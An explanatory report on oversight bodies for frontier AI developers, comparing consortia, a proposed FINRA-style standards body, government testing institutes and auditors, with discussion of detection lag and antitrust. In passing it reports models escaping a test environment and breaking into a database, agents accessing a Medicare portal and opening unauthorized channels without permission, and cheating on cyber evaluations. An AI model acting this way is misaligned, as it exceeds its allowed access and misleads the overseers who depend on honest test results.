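# Industry-wide oversight bodies for frontier AI developers and how well they can track changes in capability

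## What is an industry-wide oversight body, and what would it have to notice?

An industry-wide oversight body is an organization that sets rules for, tests or monitors several frontier developers, whoever founded or funds it. Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years the developers mostly reported on their own systems. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of all three companies wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. Outsiders might not be able to keep up, because a company's own leaders usually learn first what its newest model can do.

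There is no agreed standard for how close to the frontier a company must be for an oversight body to cover it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body set thresholds on benchmarks and treat any organization whose model passes them as a "Frontier Lab". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, would look instead at computing power, revenue and research spending. Spending is visible before a model exists, but a spending threshold would miss a company that reaches the same capability cheaply. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A body that covered only the leaders would leave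 out companies less than a year behind them.

### Why a developer's leaders usually know first

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in the development and release of a new model. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and customers get access last. A safety review takes place between each stage and the next. The middle stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. The company may therefore have used a model for a long time before customers can.

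Some models are never released to the public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, unreleased or unguarded models escaped a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model that had made headlines in May for its mathematics. The public did not have access to any of these versions.

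Companies also do most of their testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Thomas points out that the details an overseer needs are either proprietary or tacit knowledge that insiders have not written down.

### Four kinds of body

A consortium is a voluntary association of developers that shares information and practices but cannot compel its members. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas observes that it has no statutory authority, no mandatory membership and no government agency above it.

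A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which every US brokerage firm must join and which can fine its members or bar them from trading. Three AI developers are planning a similar body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the project and that it was modeled on FINRA. But the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without that oversight, the new body would do the job of an SRO with powers closer to those of a consortium, unless its members bound themselves by contract.

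A government testing institute is a public body that tests models from several developers. The British government created the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. It had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding when a New York Times reporter visited, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its US counterpart was to get about $10 million that year. The US center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An institute can test models without regulating their developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK institute says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

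There are also auditors and evaluators who work across companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, investors and insurers need them as a reliable way to check that a company has the safeguards it promises. Some evaluators are non-profits, such as METR, which measures what models can do. An independent verification organization is a private auditor that a state recognizes or licenses to check developers against safety standards. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has just legislated a framework for such organizations.

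Auditors vary widely in how much they can see. An embedded evaluator has standing access to a developer's systems, staff or records, not only to a finished model. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for evaluators with this kind of permanent access in September 2026. Other arrangements specify much less about access. Six companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that hires an auditor normally chooses which one.

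| Kind of body | Founder | Funder | Legal authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (Frontier Model Forum) | Developers | Its members | None over members | Whatever members choose to share |
| SRO (FINRA, in finance) | An industry, usually under a statute | Fees from members | Binding rules and penalties, subject to a government agency | Members' operations, through examinations and investigations |
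| Government testing institute (UK AI Security Institute) | A government | Public money | In Britain, none to demand a model | Models before release, by voluntary agreement |
| Auditors and evaluators across companies (METR; independent verification organizations) | Private firms and non-profits | Developers that hire them, or donors | None of their own; a state license can give their findings legal effect | Anything from a finished model to an embedded evaluator's standing access |

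The last two columns matter most. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, divides supervision into information gathering and discretionary authority. Its model is the bank supervisor, who can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and require changes. A body can have one of these powers without the other. The British institute, for example, has tested some of the strongest models before release but cannot order a developer to hold one back.

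### What counts as a capability change

A capability change is an increase in what a model can do that is large enough to alter its risks or the safeguards it needs. Getting better at writing sonnets, for example, would not count. The procedures in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* cover a narrower set of abilities, those that could increase risks to public safety, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, or some kinds of autonomous behavior.

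The most obvious change an oversight body would have to notice is a developer training a stronger model. For example, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and found a significant improvement on multi-step cyberattack simulations.

An old model can also turn out to be more capable than anyone had thought. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. When testers get better at it, the score rises even though the model is the same. For example, standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools) may use. When the institute raised the caps, measured capability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to be advancing.

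Someone may instead extend a model with new tools, or set many agents to work together. A model that could only describe a weakness in a website can try to break in once it has a browser and can run code. Testing one agent does not show what a hundred can do together; the behaviors in Fladgate's survey include agents that opened unauthorized channels to communicate with each other. Extension can be hard to distinguish from elicitation, because testers also give models tools. A workable rule is that elicitation uncovers ability users could already have reached, while extension adds ability they could not have reached with the means available at the time.

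The hardest change to see from outside is AI speeding up the developer's own research. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold over six months, and Anthropic has said that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code. This matters even if no single model crosses a capability threshold, because it changes how soon the next models arrive. But lines of code are a poor measure of research speed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but think it much less clear how much that will accelerate capabilities.

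### From the change to a decision

After a model's capabilities change, someone tests for the change, staff interpret the result, the company's leaders and then outsiders learn of it, and someone decides what to do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features that developers' policies share. A change that occurs between two tests can go unnoticed until the next one. Interpreting the results also takes time. A high score may reflect cheating, which the British institute found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a low score may reflect weak elicitation. Staff then pass the matter up to more senior reviewers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review a determination, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company may then decide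 to pause training, add a safeguard or cancel a release. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. The order of these steps can vary, and when an outside evaluator runs the test, outsiders may know the result before the company's leaders do.

Detection lag is the time between a capability change and the moment a given person or body knows of it. Response lag is the time between knowing of the change and taking a decision that affects the model. If the change happens at time $t_0$, party $X$ learns of it at $t_X$, and the decision comes at $t_d$, then

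$$\text{detection lag}_X = t_X - t_0, \qquad \text{response lag}_X = t_d - t_X .$$

For any party that learns before the decision, the detection lag and the response lag add up to the whole delay, $t_d - t_0$. Suppose a model gains a dangerous skill on day 0, the company's leaders learn of it on day 15, an outside body learns on day 30, and the company adds a safeguard on day 33. If better access lets the outside body learn on day 14, one day before the leaders, its detection lag falls by 16 days. But if the safeguard still arrives on day 33, the body's response lag grows from 3 days to 19 and nobody is safer, because learning earlier helps only if it changes the decision.

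The starting point $t_0$ is hard to pin down. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No single day marks the change, so someone has to choose a threshold before the lag can be measured. Elicitation raises a different problem, because the model already had the ability when training ended, so the lag starts then for leaders and outsiders alike.

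### Faster than whom?

"Leadership" hides a distinction between what a company's staff know, what its leaders know and what its leaders acknowledge.

An outside body could notice a change in capability before the developer's staff only by testing the model earlier or better than the developer's own testers. To learn of the change before the company's leaders, it would need only a faster route to what the staff already know, such as interviews or an embedded evaluator, because that information does not reach leaders automatically. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) starts from the premise that such a route could be worth creating, and argues that internal auditors could give boards and regulators higher-confidence assurance about the controls on catastrophic risk.

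Being faster than the leaders' acknowledgment is the weakest of the three, since the body only has to publish before the company does. According to Fladgate, Australia's prime minister disclosed on September 23, 2026, that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal in June, about three months earlier. This was an incident, not a capability change, and the gap alone doesn't show when OpenAI's leaders knew. An outsider who published in July would have beaten the announcement but might still have found out after OpenAI's leaders did.

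### The claimed advantages and the main doubt

One of the three claims supporters make for pooled oversight is that it allows comparison. A company knows its own models well but its rivals' mostly from outside, while a body that runs the same tests on everyone can tell a sudden advance by one developer from a gradual change across all of them. For instance, the British institute's tests of several companies' systems showed that protection against misuse varied by company.

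A pooled body sells no models, so it has less to lose than a company does when a release is delayed. Thomas argues that a company which invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and risks losing the investors who pay for its computing power. The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes a similar point from an open letter that Amodei and others signed, which says that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone.

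An oversight body can also warn the public and the rest of the industry about what it finds. In August 2026, the British institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. The Indian Express quoted the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the institute had been set up to identify such behavior and share its findings. Companies can also warn an oversight body. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* covered a declaration in November in which ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised early warnings and some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed.

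The main doubt about a pooled body is that it depends on the companies for its information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But the institute said in a September letter, cited in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

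## What can a voluntary consortium of developers share and enforce?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations, although it has a policy against lobbying. The Forum's *Our mission* says that member firms fund it through fees and that a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. In *Our purpose*, the founders had also announced an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but *Our mission* mentions only the members' board. To discipline a member, the Forum's staff would have to act against a company that helps fund and govern the Forum.

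To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The September 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* also asks for published guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks, and for safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release. Members must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. None of these criteria lets the Forum influence the outcome of a safety review or obliges a member to share the result with other members.

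The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition is broad enough that, on capability alone, it would probably admit the developers of the open-weight models that the British institute placed four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. The actual membership is much narrower. In April 2026 Thomas named Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, but no Chinese developer belongs either, nor do smaller companies such as Canada's Cohere.

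### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
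- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on who is attacking, by what route and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, the same kinds that the Forum's testing procedures cover.

A capability change in a member's own model would fall under the last of these, so the agreement at least covers the information an oversight body most needs.

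The Forum describes its information-sharing agreement as voluntary and says that it "enables" signatories to share information, but it doesn't oblige them to. Only members may send or receive information. In February 2026 the Forum planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on that in May.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients of shared information to nine uses. These include improving safeguards, designing safety tests and planning for incidents, but not warning the public or a government. For example, a company told about a rival model's new hacking ability may build a test for it, but may not use the information to improve its own model's hacking.

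The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property. It has not published the agreement. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that this made it impossible to check whether or how the Forum would enforce the terms. The Forum's descriptions mention no penalty for a member that sends nothing.

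Governments are also outside the arrangement, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might appropriately share with them. In June, Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, and he asked policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of building new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The Forum also wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It worries that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a near miss means they must also tell a regulator. This is plausible, but the separation also allows a company to warn five competitors without warning anyone who has the legal power to act.

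Meserole testified that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody, but that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. As evidence of the trend, he cited a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos. Even policymakers who follow such a trend closely can use it only to estimate when some company will reach a given level, and can't tell from it which company already has.

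### What members have shared so far

Little is public about how the agreement has been used, and most of it comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Even before the agreement, the Forum arranged briefings for researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and on OpenAI's threat reports. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum said that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it didn't give dates, the number of exchanges or an example of a model that a member changed as a result.

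The best-documented use of the Forum is to detect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to distill their models in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

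Preventing unauthorized distillation can improve safety, because a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Unauthorized distillation also costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit every year, according to one person familiar with official US estimates. The companies' work against it shows that rivals can cooperate through the Forum when they have a common opponent and a common financial interest. It is weaker evidence that they would share information when doing so would hurt their own interests.

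### Why competitors hold back

A company that tells its rivals about a dangerous new ability also reveals that it is achievable. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, its competitors also learn that a product is probably on the way, and they may be able to guess what sort of training produced the result. The limits on use help a little, but competitors' research directors will still know what the developer has achieved.

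Liability is another reason not to share warnings. A plaintiff could use a written warning to show that a company knew about a danger before it released the model. The Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency.

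A private channel can ease some of these fears. The commenter who complained about the unpublished agreement also suggested that a company's lawyers and communications staff might approve sharing sensitive safety research with other labs even if they would never approve publishing it. Companies may therefore share some information through the Forum that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

### What antitrust law allows

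Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

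*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why antitrust law is a problem for a joint slowdown. Companies that agree to stop developing or releasing models are, at least in form, agreeing to limit output. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not their customers. But a company would have to litigate for years to find out, and it could owe triple damages if it lost.

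The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead's example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The companies then investigate the capability, find ways to reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

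If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low because there is no agreement, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

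A consortium has a legal reason to keep its rules weak. The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that would make members stick to a pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that the members had an unlawful agreement.

Sharing threat reports carries much less antitrust risk. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes several antitrust experts who pointed to an earlier statement by the US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Sharing test methods should also carry little risk as long as each company decides for itself how to respond to a bad result. But if members agree that a failed test blocks a release, they are again limiting output.

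Release dates are riskier to discuss. If competitors exchange their planned dates and then all postpone, a court could infer that they had agreed to do so. Test results for an unreleased model are harder to classify, because they are safety information but also reveal a good deal about a company's next product. But other developers would most need to see these results if they wanted to learn of a capability change early.

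### The proposed waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called for the industry to slow down and for the government to let competitors coordinate the slowdown. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, responded within days at an event at Georgetown University. Speaking in a personal capacity and without naming Anthropic, he objected to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate, so "everyone should be deeply suspicious". According to Fladgate, he also warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

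The companies' request may have gone further than Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Others think no waiver is necessary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three didn't need a waiver to talk. Antitrust experts and some smaller competitors argued that existing legal doctrines allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe.

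Lehane is probably right about most conversations, including nearly everything the Forum is known to have done. But if Felstead has read the precedents correctly, existing doctrines give companies that agree to slow down much less protection than the critics of the waiver suggest.

A waiver might not be enough, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own antitrust cases, and a federal agency's decision not to sue doesn't bind them. Less formal permission has the same limit. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #188*, the White House accord of September 2026 gave the labs the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. That may reassure the labs about federal enforcement, but not about a lawsuit from a customer.

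Felstead would prefer a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon. In the meantime, he wants the Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, to say when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reported on December 1 that both companies were again calling publicly for constraints on the most advanced models.

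### Would the large developers shut out the small ones?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and CEO, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He doesn't dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

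His charge holds even if everyone acts in good faith. If the leading developers sincerely believe in a slowdown and agree on one, customers wait longer for better models and keep paying the leaders for the current ones. The leaders also write safety tests for the whole industry and naturally base them on what they already do. A $5 million testing program is a negligible expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a startup. Consortium members also warn each other about attacks, so a company outside the consortium has a less secure product and finds it harder to win customers. Each of these steps has a safety justification, and together they protect the companies that took them from competition.

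The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass. The comparison has become more relevant now that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's side replies that its proposals do the opposite. A post defending them, archived by the newsletter The Code, notes that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. It also says Anthropic favors stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a slowdown that would hold back only the best models while others catch up. Such a slowdown would hurt the leaders' business. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following safety rules is not what keeps newcomers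 out.

These are good replies on cost, but they do little to address Gomez's complaint over who writes the rules. Thomas proposes a supervising agency and a public comment process, in which a potential competitor could object to a rule before it took effect. A voluntary consortium has neither. Exemptions also make oversight harder, because a company that can catch up without constraints may reach a dangerous capability while nobody outside the company is monitoring it.

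### What a consortium learns when members choose what to send

Consortium members learn something definite only when another member reports a dangerous capability. If a developer reports nothing, its model may not have changed, or the developer may have missed the change or chosen not to disclose it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a member's model gained a dangerous capability in the past three months, and $r$ the probability that the member would have noticed and reported it. If members never send false reports, the probability that the capability is there despite the silence is

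$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 20%. If members report 30% of such changes, silence lowers the probability only to about 15%. If they report 95%, silence lowers it to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but outsiders can't supply real ones for the Forum because it doesn't publish how often members report a capability of concern. Its public accounts include no case of a member using the channel to warn the others about a new ability in its own unreleased model.

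Members also choose when to report. Employees would normally clear news about an unreleased model with lawyers and senior managers before sharing it, so the company's leaders will usually know before the consortium does. The Forum does try to connect the teams who work directly on each risk, so a specialist at one company could in principle hear about a result before the chief executive of the company that produced it.

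A consortium is more useful for spreading better elicitation techniques. If one member discovers a way of prompting that gets much better results from its own model, the others can try it on theirs. This helps each company find abilities it had overlooked sooner, and nobody has to reveal what an unreleased model can do. The jailbreak collections and evaluation datasets that the Forum describes are suited to this, although it hasn't said whether they have ever exposed a capability that a member had missed.

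Companies could also give up some of their discretion by contract. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, under which neither would retain the other's data. Each company could then look for problems without waiting for the other to report them, but the agreement would cover only models already on sale. Musk has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, which would give them a chance to find a dangerous capability before customers could use it.

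## How would a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA work?

FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokers, can demand information from its members, while the Frontier Model Forum can only ask its members for it. Several proposals in 2026 would have given a body like FINRA power over frontier developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning one themselves, but without a government agency to oversee it, as FINRA has.

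### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but membership is compulsory and its rules bind members with the force of law. It also licenses people who work in the securities industry, resolves disputes and monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

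The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts rules, and the SEC decides whether they take effect. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete parts of them, although it rarely does (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's staff examine member firms and bring cases against those that break the rules. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

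FINRA's member brokerage firms pay for it and help run it, but they can't outvote the public governors, who hold 12 seats on the board to the industry's 10. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent tie to one.

The SEC has broad power over this system. In November 2026 it proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a market surveillance database run by a FINRA-supervised organization. The SEC ordered its creation after the 2010 "flash crash", which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* describes the database as the only comprehensive source of its kind and crucial to investigations of market conduct. An AI body would start without a comparable database, because no regulator receives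 a continuous record of every developer's training runs and test results.

### What Hassabis proposed

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, though he doesn't say how many seats each group would get. The industry would provide most of the funding. The budget would have to be large because the body would compete with developers for staff and need a lot of computing power for its tests.

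Hassabis's benchmark thresholds would apply to American and foreign models, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. He would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Testers would also check whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or show signs of deception, and whether models reason in text that people can read. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult developers when writing them. Later it would build its own held-out tests, which developers couldn't train a model to pass because they wouldn't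 have seen them.

At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could submit a model three days before release and still comply.

Once the tests had proved good enough, a developer would have to pass its model through them before deploying it in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would make that judgment, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticized the voluntary start. He said he understood the pragmatic case for it but there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

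Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Without a statute, this coordination would face the antitrust problems Felstead describes.

The proposal quickly won support. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar and generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct federal control. Amodei wanted a federal agency instead. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said his talks with the administration had been "very positive" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

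### How federal oversight dropped out

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA and overseen by the SEC. According to the report, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal.

Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations. That seems overstated, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a similar body for the power grid. Thomas agrees that the SEC has unmatched experience with such bodies but thinks it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the government's testing center, CAISSI (called CAISI when he wrote).

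A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the talks began before Amodei's public call for coordination in September. Altman said that the leading labs had to set up a standards body even if the US government did not back one.

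The companies had wanted federal oversight. On September 24, The Information reported that they would go ahead without it and would tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The White House had drafted an executive order, but according to Stan it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, writing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. These explanations are compatible, and both come from The Information's unnamed sources. The draft order may have been meant to carry out Bessent's plan, but the link is unconfirmed.

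Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House then told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. If that is right, any large company that dislikes federal oversight can delay it by refusing to agree.

The new body would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organizations that test models before deployment. It would also define what the developers' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice. Members of the working group disagree about whether the body should test models itself. Some think CAISSI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

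| | Hassabis's proposal | Bessent plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | July 14, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | September 24, 2026 |
| Evidence | Hassabis's own essay | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | The Information's unnamed sources; OpenAI has confirmed work on a standards body |
| Government supervisor | Federal, agency not named | SEC | None |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear | Unclear |
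| Funding | Mostly from industry | Unclear | Unclear |
| Models covered | All that pass its benchmarks, including foreign and open ones | Frontier models; threshold unclear | Those that pass its benchmarks; Meta and many open-model developers not expected in the first round |
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear | Outside testers; its own role is under debate |
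| Review before release | Up to 30 days, at first voluntary | Unclear | Standards for testing; length unclear |
| Enforcement | Eventually, no US deployment without a pass | Unclear | Not set out |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not adopted | Apparently stalled | No launch announced |

The reported candidates to lead the Standards Authority come from both parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano were reported as possible scientific advisers. Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Under FINRA's definition of independence, that board seat would probably disqualify him from serving as a public governor, although it need not prevent him from giving advice. Some of those named had reportedly not yet been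 approached.

Without a supervisor, the body would behave differently. Thomas argues that an unsupervised self-regulatory organization serves its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies its legal duties and then stopping. It keeps working on the rules only if a government agency can credibly threaten to write them instead. In his design, the supervisor could request a rule on a topic by a deadline and impose its own if the organization's proposal was inadequate. The Standards Authority would face no such threat and wouldn't even have legal duties to satisfy.

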